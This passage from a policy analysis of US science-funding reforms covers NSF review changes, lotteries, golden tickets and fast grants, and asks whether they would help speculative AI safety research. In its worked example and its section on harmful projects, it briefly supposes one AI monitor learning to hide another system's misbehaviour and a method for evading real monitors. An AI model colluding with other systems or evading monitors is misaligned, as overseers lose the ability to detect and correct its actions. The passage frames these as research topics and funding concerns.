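|---|---|---|
| Judge intellectual merit and broader impacts | Statute and Board policy | Congress, though the Board can refine the definitions |
| Consider alternatives to traditional review | Statute | Congress |
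| Get at least two reviews of a full proposal | NSF's policy guide | NSF |
| Hold a panel discussion | NSF's staff manual | NSF |
| Limit the size of fast grants | NSF's policy guide | NSF |

Golden tickets would fit into NSF's review system fairly easily because its reviewers only advise. The agency could tell programme officers to give special weight to a proposal that one reviewer had championed. Officers could also use a draw to choose which of several well-reviewed proposals to recommend.

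The National Science Board (2026) recently reviewed its own part of the rules. In its survey, 96% of NSF staff thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half thought so for broader impacts. The Board recommended keeping both criteria and trying to rename the second "Societal Benefits". It also wants reviewers from a wider range of disciplines, employers and regions.

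None of the recommendations include lotteries or golden tickets. But according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, the Board also called for changes to review processes to strengthen accountability and promote continuous improvement, which leaves room for experiments. NSF reported that the Board would work with the agency's leaders on how to pursue more bold research.

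### Two reviews and fewer panels

In December 2025 NSF used its discretion to loosen its review rules. A 43-day government shutdown had left it with a backlog of proposals, and it had fewer staff to handle them. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo dated 1 December, explained the changes. A public notice, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (NSF 26-200, 2025), put several of them into effect on 8 December, a week earlier than the date COSSA gives.

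The minimum number of reviews for most full proposals fell from three to two, and an NSF employee can write one of them. The memo allows this only in rare cases when the agency fails to get two outside reviews, and only if the employee has the right expertise and no conflict of interest. The public notice leaves out these conditions.

McKenzie (2026) reported in *NSF changes grant review requirements* that the changes were meant to reduce the burden on NSF's staff. But relying on fewer reviews adds noise. If a single review is as reliable as those in the Norwegian data (0.18 to 0.29), three reviews together have a reliability of 0.40 to 0.55, and two have a reliability of 0.31 to 0.45.

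The memo, unlike the notice, covers panel discussions. Programme officers could already decline low-scoring proposals without a discussion. The memo announced that they would also be able to recommend an award without one if the individual reviews supported it. Panel members would lose the right to request discussion of a proposal the officer had set aside. When a panel does meet, its summary should normally be no longer than five sentences, including a note of any significant disagreement.

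These changes could affect proposals with split reviews differently across NSF. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that the biology directorate uses panel discussions for proposals with variable scores. Elsewhere, an officer could recommend or decline such a proposal without a panel discussion.

The notice also raised the limits on two existing kinds of fast grant. A RAPID grant, for urgent research, can now pay up to $300,000 instead of $200,000 over at most a year. An EAGER grant, for early-stage exploratory work, can pay up to $400,000 instead of $300,000 over two years. NSF therefore doesn't need a new law to make more fast grants. Kratsios complains that the agency underuses its fast mechanisms and that they often run behind schedule.

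### Is staff discretion a golden ticket?

A programme officer who backs a disputed proposal acts much like a reviewer with a golden ticket. Under the new rules, if the officer writes the one internal review, one enthusiastic outsider could write the other, so two people could provide all the scientific judgement behind an award.

But an NSF officer's discretion has no fixed limit. A Villum reviewer has one vote per round, while an NSF officer can recommend many proposals, safe or risky, and can also reject unusual ones before a panel sees them. Senior staff can refuse the officer's recommendations. A golden ticket reserves a small share of the money for ideas that divide reviewers, whereas wider discretion helps those ideas only if the officers like them.

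The two can also work together. NSF could give each program officer a small budget only for proposals that reviewers disagree on, and require a written reason for each award.

### Could an agency defend a draw?

Government-wide grant regulations require agencies to publish their selection criteria and to conduct a merit review that aims to select the recipients most likely to achieve the programme's goals. A tie-break lottery fits that aim because it is used only when reviewers cannot tell which proposal is more likely to succeed. A lottery among all fundable proposals is harder to justify if reviewers had good reasons to prefer some of them. The agency would need to show that those preferences did little to predict which proposals would succeed, or define the programme's goal as exploring a broad range of ideas.

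Courts can set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The legal test is about the agency's reasoning, so a lottery isn't necessarily arbitrary in this sense. An agency that had 30 acceptable proposals, money for 12 and evidence that its reviewers couldn't rank them reliably would have a rational explanation for drawing lots. Its position would be much weaker if it hadn't announced the lottery beforehand or had ignored its own entry criteria.

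The federal government has used lotteries for other purposes. Congress ordered one for diversity visas, which go to people from countries that send few immigrants to the US. In the 1980s it also allowed the Federal Communications Commission to award radio licences by lottery. Speculators filed huge numbers of applications for mobile phone licences, and Congress later replaced most of the lotteries with auctions. A grant lottery with an easy entry test could also attract bulk applications.

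In both cases Congress had approved the draw. The H-1B visa for skilled workers is a closer precedent, because the immigration service adopted random selection in its own regulations. A federal court in Oregon upheld that method in 2017. But the case concerned applicants who met a fixed legal standard, so it doesn't settle whether a science agency may draw lots among proposals of different quality.

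The agency should also tell applicants who lose a draw that their proposal qualified, and send them the reviews. Some applicants may get a clearer explanation this way than under NIH's plan to replace exact scores with broad bands. Marcum (2026) objects in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that programme staff without exact scores may have to build their own undocumented rankings from the written critiques. If NIH can't defend the differences between proposals in the same band, an announced draw would at least leave a record of how it chose.

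An auditor would also need to check that nobody had rigged the draw. Computer lotteries usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same result. If staff could pick the seed in private, they could keep trying seeds until a favoured proposal won, which would take four tries on average for a proposal with a 25% chance. The agency could prevent this by publishing the list of entrants, then using a seed that nobody at the agency controls, such as the result of a later state lottery.

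### Who signs the award?

Executive Order 14332, which President Trump issued in August 2025, prevents agencies from making awards automatic, whether by golden ticket or lottery. It requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants. Agencies may still use peer review, but the appointees must treat its recommendations as advisory and may not routinely defer to them.

NSF's December memo removed the need for outside review of conference and workshop proposals up to $200,000, but to comply with the order, the agency's Chief Science Officer must still give final approval to even these small awards.

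The order also told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise the government-wide grant regulations. OMB released a draft in May 2026. The main change would be to let political appointees overrule the career staff who usually follow peer review panels' advice on which proposals to fund. Scientific American reported that the draft would give appointees, rather than the panels, the power to choose proposals, but panels at NIH and NSF don't legally have that power now.

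NSF drafted its own new rules to match. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reported in July that senior leaders would review funding recommendations. NSF would also gain broader powers to cut or end awards, including when its priorities changed. The agency has since shelved its plan to align its rules with OMB's proposal, but that doesn't cancel the executive order.

### What did the White House ask for?

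Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* on 21 July 2026, with a memo to agencies on research priorities for the 2028 budget. The report argues that panels too often fund "the least divisive ideas rather than the most promising". It recommends golden tickets that "empower individual reviewers to champion ambitious proposals", and fast grants that "deliver rapid funding decisions".

The memo, which Kratsios signed with OMB's director, Russell Vought, is more cautious. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* describes it as containing "specific directives", but few of its passages on funding methods are orders:

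| Subject | What the memo asks of agencies | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Golden tickets | To "study, pilot, and evaluate" new mechanisms, which could include tickets | No |
| Fast grants | To "consider establishing or expanding" them where the law allows | No |
| Lotteries | Nothing | No |
| Metascience | To assess whether to set up a capability for evaluating and testing funding methods | No |
| Action plan | To submit one within 90 days | Yes, for agencies with at least $3 billion for research |

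The plans were due by 19 October. Each had to include specific actions on every group of practices in the memo. One group was new funding mechanisms, but an agency could meet that requirement with prizes or longer grants and leave out golden tickets.

The memo's golden ticket is also weaker than Villum Fonden's. It would let "individual agency technical reviewers recommend unconventional proposals", so the agency would still make the decision. That wording is compatible with the executive order. The memo tells agencies to stay within their legal authority, so it doesn't exempt NIH from the majority rule.

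Its version of a fast grant would have an application of a few pages and a review of less than a month. That is far slower than Fast Grants but would still be a large change for NIH. Kratsios writes that someone who applies to NIH in February is lucky to get an answer by the end of the year.

City Journal lists lotteries among the mechanisms the report urges agencies to try, but the report's funding chapter mentions them only in passing, as something the UK's Metascience Unit has studied. An agency that wanted to hold a lottery would have to rely on the memo's general support for new mechanisms.

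Kratsios also makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. He claims that Denmark's golden tickets help to rescue high-risk breakthroughs and attract better reviewers, but Villum Fonden doesn't appear to have published results showing either. He writes that a private programme, apparently Fast Grants, made funding decisions quickly without any significant loss of scientific quality, but the programme had no comparison group.

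### What has NSF done since?

On 17 August 2026 NSF opened calls worth more than $1.5 billion for basic research. In NSF's announcement, Kratsios linked the calls to the report's priorities. According to Stone, the calls let exceptional researchers ask for awards of five years or longer.

In the letter of 10 September, Stone promised experiments with distributed peer review and new ways to measure novelty, as well as golden tickets and more short grants. Stone did not list lotteries among the examples. Stone still calls NSF's ordinary merit review the "gold standard", and every project funded through an experiment would have to meet the agency's standards of scientific rigour.

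The new Office of Metascience is supposed to find out whether the changes work. It sits within the director's office and works across all of NSF's directorates, according to NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*. NSF has promised that the office will share its experiments and findings publicly. That would improve on the earlier golden-ticket pilot, whose results rebuilding.tech warned might never become public. The office will also work with UKRI. In a note introducing the letter, Stone wrote that it would help NSF expand what works and drop the rest.

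The office's influence will depend on whether it can make the rest of NSF take part. Kratsios argues that metascience units need the authority to run experiments and compel programme offices to join them, or they will only produce reports. One suggestion is to give each unit money to pass on to programme managers who participate.

NIH is setting up a similar body, the Office of Research Economics, Planning, and Analysis. According to IFP, the office's job is to do economic research and support replications. IFP wants metascience units in general to focus on pilots and controlled experiments in how agencies choose awards.

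### Reform or political control?

Many researchers worry less about golden tickets than about who would use them. Zhang spoke to experts who thought a metascience office was good in theory but doubted NSF's motives. Mary Feeney, who once directed NSF's programme for research on science itself, said such an office must be "independent and trusted" rather than a cover for a political agenda.

In Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report*, former NSF director Neal Lane objects to both the report and the new grant rules. He calls the report dismissive of peer review and points out that agencies could adapt the earlier government-wide guidance, whereas the new regulation would bind all of them as written. The regulation could make it harder for NSF to run the experiments the White House is asking for.

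Supporters reply that panel review has had too little competition. In Marginal Revolution's *Alec Stapp on the new Science report from Michael Kratsios* (2026), IFP co-founder Alec Stapp welcomes the report's mix of fast grants, prizes and other mechanisms, and its promise to reduce paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists calls the report "a timely, constructive contribution" in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*. Both IFP and the Federation had promoted some of these ideas before the White House took them up.

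Kratsios argues that elected officials should decide what public research is for, and that scientists should design and carry it out. Another complaint in the report is that scientists who receive grants often serve as the reviewers who award them. But the executive order gives political appointees a say in choosing between proposals on the same topic, which is a scientific judgement as well as a spending decision.

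A fair draw limits that influence, as long as officials can't reject the winners afterwards. Suppose 40 proposals compete for 10 grants, so each has a 25% chance. If an appointee vetoes any of 10 particular proposals that win and draws again, those 10 have no chance and each of the other 30 has a 33% chance, though the process would still look like a lottery among 40 to outsiders.

An agency could reduce this risk by having senior officials approve or reject every proposal in the pool before the draw and record a reason for each rejection. This could satisfy the order's requirement for individual review while making political exclusions easier to see. It wouldn't stop officials from excluding a whole field or protect an award from being terminated later.

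Golden tickets offer less protection, because their effect depends on which reviewers receive them. An agency could give tickets only to reviewers it expected to share its priorities, and so fund those priorities while claiming to support unconventional science. Choosing ticket holders at random from a large pool of qualified outside scientists would make that harder, as would publishing the reasons for their choices after the awards.

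## Would these reforms help speculative AI safety proposals?

No public agency appears to have tried lotteries, golden tickets or fast grants on AI safety proposals and published the results. The UK piloted a different method, distributed review, in an AI fellowship scheme. The case for these reforms in AI safety therefore rests on results from other fields and on the experience of private funders, several of which already let one person approve a grant.

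AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of it rests on premises everyone accepts, such as that a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian. A proposal is speculative if its methods or premises lack an established record or agreement among reviewers, as when a project assumes that AI systems will one day work together to evade human control.

### Why panels might handle them badly

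A reviewer of an AI safety proposal may think the danger is imaginary, and a better experimental design won't change that reviewer's score. Reviewers of a malaria proposal may doubt the method, but they won't doubt that malaria kills people. The average score for an AI safety proposal therefore mixes judgments about whether the problem is real with judgments about whether the project would help solve it.

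People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about what would help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a private funder, gives most of its money to work on reducing existential risks from AI, such as human extinction. In 2026 its organizers asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose net benefit was disputed, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the AI safety grants platform Manifund. For comparison, SFF recommended 115 grants in that year's main round.

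Short track records are another difficulty, because NSF's reviewers have to consider applicants' qualifications. Joseph Bloom had worked as an independent researcher for only six months when he received $25,000 through Manifund in 2023. A panel would have had little evidence of his qualifications at the time. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The field may also move faster than a review cycle. NSF tries to decide within six months. If a result will be useful for only a year, as can happen with tests of current AI models, that wait removes half its value. Speed matters for only part of the field, though, because a theorem about how machines learn may stay useful for decades.

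These are reasons to expect trouble, but nobody appears to have measured it by comparing panels' scores for speculative AI safety proposals with their scores for other kinds.

### What has NSF funded?

NSF's main test case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, with up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones.

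The call defined unsafe behaviour broadly enough to include systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many AI safety researchers fear. But applicants had to define end-to-end safety for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would rigorously check it. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four required sections, including a safety plan and a plan for validating it.

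Those requirements suit research on robots better than research on dangers that may appear only in future AI systems. A team can crash a simulated car a million times, but it is much harder to validate a defence against a kind of deception that no current system is capable of.

NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, about half the planned total. Nine concern robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for making machine learning safer. One of these, at the University of Virginia, creates rare but realistic traffic scenarios to find failures in self-driving software. The other two deal with generative AI. A Harvard project, the only one of the 11 with "long term" in its title, is working on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is developing ways to verify and enforce safety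 constraints on what an AI system generates.

The list doesn't show that the panel rejected speculative work, because researchers with speculative ideas may have read the requirements and decided not to apply. NSF keeps reviews confidential, and there appears to be no public record of the proposals it declined.

But that evidence exists. NSF let Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures observe the review process and see proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. With NSF's permission, someone could check whether scores varied more for proposals with disputed premises than for others, and whether the panel rejected those proposals more often.

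NSF now has a second programme in this area, AI Forge, which it developed with DARPA to fund university research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work inside), control and resistance to attack (NSF's *AI Forge*). DARPA justifies the programme by noting that many problems get little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use (DARPA's *AI Forge*, 2026).

AI Forge is better suited to a fast-moving field. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of an early notice, describes high-risk projects of up to a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million each. Teams submit short abstracts, and the first selection was due to end in a Pitch Day, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. But the programme is open only to US universities, so it can't fund independent researchers.

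### One proposal, five procedures

Suppose two researchers ask for $150,000 to spend a year studying AI monitors. Companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, and the researchers want to know whether a monitor could learn to hide misbehavior by the system it watches. Reviewers who take this danger seriously give the proposal 5 out of 5, and the rest, who think the danger is science fiction, give it 2.

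Three reviewers, picked at random, read the proposal. Suppose also that a supporter with a golden ticket would spend it on this proposal one time in ten. The same arithmetic as for Villum Fonden's decisive votes then gives these chances:

| Reviewers who accept the premise | At least two supporters | At least one supporter | Someone uses a ticket on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% | 22% |
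| 50% | 50% | 88% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 14% | 1.5% |

A tie-break lottery helps a speculative proposal only if most of the proposal's reviewers already accept its premise. With two supporters and one sceptic, the proposal averages 4. It enters the draw if the funding line falls near 4, and it could still lose. With only one supporter, it averages 3, which is probably too far below the line to enter the draw.

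Under New Zealand's current rule for Explorer Grants, a speculative AI safety proposal would need yes votes from two of its three reviewers to enter the lottery. Like any lottery that follows a screen, this one can't help proposals that the reviewers have already rejected. If the funder admitted every proposal with at least one yes vote, and 20% of reviewers accepted the proposal's premise, its chance of reaching the draw would rise from 10% to 49%. Its overall chance of funding would improve as long as the change made the pool less than about 4.7 times as large.

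A golden ticket funds a speculative safety proposal only if one reviewer prefers it to everything else they read and the funder honours the ticket. At NSF, the officials who review awards would also have to approve it. A ticket gives the proposal a worse chance than a majority vote if half the reviewers accept its premise, but a better one if only 5% do. When support drops from 20% to 5%, the chance of a majority falls by a factor of 14, while the chance of a ticket falls by a factor of four.

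Under a fast grant scheme, a speculative AI safety proposal needs one or two sympathetic people with the authority to fund it. Speed could work against the proposal, because a reviewer with only a few minutes may judge an unfamiliar idea on first impression. The applicants would do better with a reviewer who already knows the argument. At NSF, a programme officer who liked the idea could consider an EAGER grant.

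A **focused research organization** (FRO) would be too large and premature for this proposal, because two people can do the work and nobody yet knows whether the effect exists. A funder that hesitates to risk $150,000 on a disputed premise is unlikely to risk $30 million on it. If the first study found that monitors cover for other systems, an FRO might later build a large set of tests for every developer to use. It would still need a funder with a suitable call for proposals, and none of the five X-Labs topics is AI safety.

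### Funders that let one person decide

SFF already uses something close to a golden ticket. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve grants alone from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded these grants.

An unpopular idea is much more likely to be funded if it has 40 possible supporters rather than three. Suppose each has a 5% chance of accepting the premise of the AI monitor proposal, and one in ten of those who accept it would fund the proposal. If they decide independently, the proposal's chance of a grant is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%, compared with 1.5% when three reviewers hold tickets. In practice, not every Speculator will read every application, and people chosen by the same fund are likely to share some opinions.

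Speculators also have something at stake, because later evaluations of their grants change their budgets (SFF, 2025). In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. Evaluators in SFF's next main round then value the grant at $33,000, measured against the best use of money in that round. If the Speculator is also an evaluator, their own opinion is left out. Tallinn has set aside enough to pay three times the $33,000, so the Speculator's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the grant worthless, the budget would have stayed at $150,000.

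This gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully, which an ordinary golden ticket doesn't. It also encourages them to back whatever the next group of evaluators will like, which could bring back the caution that single-person decisions are supposed to avoid. Speculators may still support projects they expect the evaluators to dislike, but one who did so repeatedly would run out of money.

A Speculator can approve a Speculation Grant within a week of the request, but SFF sets no deadline for a decision, and applicants must submit the full application for the main round. Receiving a Speculation Grant is also the only way to guarantee evaluation in that round, so one Speculator's support is enough to get a proposal in front of the evaluators. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants.

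The main round is much slower. In 2026, applications closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. The head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward.

Manifund's regranting programme similarly gives experts their own budgets. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, mostly in small grants that they could approve alone. Manifund can get money to urgent projects less than a week after a regrantor recommends them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects since the programme began, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant.

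Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* makes the case for the programme by picking out its successes. The main one is Timaeus, a research group first funded by four regrantors in 2023. It later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

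This isn't an independent evaluation, and the calculation measures the money Timaeus attracted rather than the value of its research. It also assumes the 2023 grant deserves full credit for its share. If there was a 90% chance that somebody else would have funded Timaeus, the expected gain from Manifund's grant was only about $760,000. This one success covers the cost of the whole programme only if the grant deserves at least 68% of the credit for it.

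Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, combines single-person grants with a larger round. Donors can give people they choose a budget for making immediate grants. If evaluators later recommend money for the same project, that money first repays the person who funded it early. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, says no evaluator or donor can block another donor's grant. The organizers expected the first round to distribute about $45 million but had not published the results by 1 November.

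### Small grants and a fund that closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialized in early, speculative projects that were too small for most large funders. It began in 2017, and EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore a little over $40,000.

The fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its outgoing managers says that many of the most exciting grants were also the hardest to make. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics carried legal or reputational risks for the charity behind the fund. The manager gradually came to consider only grants the charity could easily handle. A public agency has at least as many legal and political limits, so giving its staff more discretion might not let them fund the most unusual projects.

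The managers also worked part-time and thought their other work was more valuable. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations (Giving What We Can, *Transformative AI Fund*). The evaluation was favourable, but it didn't compare the fund's projects with those a panel would have chosen. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and started with about $1 million.

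BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, now makes small grants at a much higher rate. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, almost all of them that year, for a total of $9.15 million. Some funded work on biological risks. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000, and the application form takes about 15 minutes.

The table compares the funders' own figures for how long applicants wait:

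| Scheme | Who decides | Usual or maximum grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| SFF Speculation Grants | One Speculator | Limited by the Speculator's budget | From one week, with no deadline |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | BlueDot | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | Usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
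| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Outside experts advise NSF staff | Up to $1.5 million | 6 months (target) |

The private schemes are faster, but most of their grants are far smaller. None of these funders has published a comparison of the projects it funded with those it rejected.

No funder in Manifund's bulletin appears to use a lottery, although one recent competition would have suited one. The website grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants in summer 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. If the funder had chosen among the endorsed proposals by lottery, each would have had a 36% chance. The losers would also have formed a fair comparison group for measuring what a grant of about $30,000 achieves.

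### What if no reviewer is sympathetic?

Of these methods, only a lottery held before review can help a proposal that every reviewer rejects, and it helps only by reducing the number of competing proposals. A funder can look for a wider range of reviewers, but it then has to decide in advance which unpopular opinions deserve consideration.

The private funders have this problem too. Five of the 18 Speculators that SFF names are also among the 15 evaluators that Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give money through both organizations. An applicant rejected by one may therefore face some of the same people at the other.

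Some reviewers may also consider an idea speculative when others consider it conventional. Several of the Speculators are well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, so the AI monitor proposal might do well with them. A proposal that assumes such warnings are mistaken, and that safety research should concentrate on something else, might do better at NSF. This is a reason to have several funders with different reviewers, whatever procedure each one uses.

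### Can a small grant buy enough computing?

Fast grants and single-person grants tend to be small, while experiments on AI models can be expensive. If renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, costs $3 an hour, a $50,000 grant spent entirely on computing would pay for eight GPUs for 87 days. That is enough for many experiments on small, publicly released models, but far too little to train a model like those of the leading companies.

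The AI monitor study could probably start with existing models, and mathematical work needs little computing. For other projects, a funder can provide computing separately from the grant. The UK's government-led Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits alongside its grants, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in the UK.

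A small grant can also pay for the evidence an applicant needs to win a larger one. This works only if a larger funder is willing to look at the results, and its panel may still reject the proposal's premise.

### Harmful projects need only one supporter too

Letting more people approve grants on their own also helps bad proposals. If each of 40 people has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 87%. A panel that required a majority would hardly ever approve the project.

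This matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because some of the work could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. To study how a monitor might cover for another AI system, researchers may have to train one to do it. If they published the full method, someone could use it to evade real monitors. A useless project wastes at most the grant money, but a dangerous result can do more harm than that.

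SFF warns in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that individuals rather than a group selected the grants, and that the grants may not fit the fund's long-term vision. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid an earlier Speculation Grant to the same person.

A funder could judge a proposal's promise separately from its potential for harm. One person's support would be enough for a proposal to go ahead, unless specialists found a specific danger. They would have to explain the danger in writing and could not block a project just because they thought its premise was silly. For immediate grants, Lightcone Commons lets donors choose a checklist, a personal review or no check at all. SFF's panel of outside organizations advises on disputed grants but cannot veto them.

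Such a check takes time, and specialists may call an idea dangerous when they simply dislike it. A funder could reserve it for projects that create risky models or methods and let theoretical work go ahead without it.

### Do private funders already fill the gap?

Private funding for AI safety is now much larger than NSF's programme of $20 million over two years. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. The true total is lower, because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks.

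But much of that money is hard to apply for if you are a researcher with an unusual idea and no connections. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total and usually finds projects through its own research, though it also runs open calls on set subjects. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and together they expect to give away about $142 million, or 8% of the total.

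Another advantage of public money is that it doesn't depend on a few donors or on companies that build AI. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. A researcher whose findings would embarrass an AI company may prefer a grant from an agency with no stake in the company, although a government can have its own reasons to dislike a result.

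If public agencies concentrate on what private funders do badly, small rapid grants may not be the best place to start. BlueDot can answer applicants within days, which NSF would struggle to match. Private funders offer fewer open competitions for projects that need several years and $500,000 or more, and those proposals are the most likely to go to a panel.

### Changing the reviewers instead of the procedure

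The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, took a different approach in July 2025 when it set up the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. *The Alignment Project*, its call for applications, took the risk from misaligned systems as its starting point, so reviewers did not have to be convinced that the problem was worth studying. The call also invited applications from people new to the subject.

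In the invented example, the choice of reviewers matters more than any change of procedure. If 20% of reviewers accept the premise, the AI monitor proposal has a 10% chance of winning over at least two of three reviewers. If the funder draws reviewers from a group in which 80% accept it, the chance rises to 90%. Adding golden tickets to the first panel would help far less.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI assessed them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, which is 59% of the shortlist but less than 7.5% of all applications.

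The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system with as little agency as possible, which is meant to have no hidden aims of its own. These projects deal much more directly with the behaviour of advanced AI than the NSF awards do.

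The comparison suggests that the wording of a call matters a great deal. NSF's programme was also about AI safety and used expert reviewers, but it asked for rigorous guarantees about particular systems, and most of the projects it funded fit that description. Because AISI and NSF asked for different things, the comparison isn't a fair test of the two panels.

Reviewers in a dedicated programme can still be cautious. AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first stage, and a speculative proposal from unknown researchers is most likely to fail on the feasibility and team capability criteria. Specialists may also share assumptions about which approaches to alignment are worth trying. Golden tickets could help at the first stage. AISI could have let each reviewer use one to add a rejected application to the shortlist, which would have given reviewers more to read but committed no grant money.

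Dedicated programmes can also be short-lived. When AISI announced the winners, it planned to open another round in the summer. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who misses a call like this one has to go back to the general panels, where most reviewers may not accept the premise.
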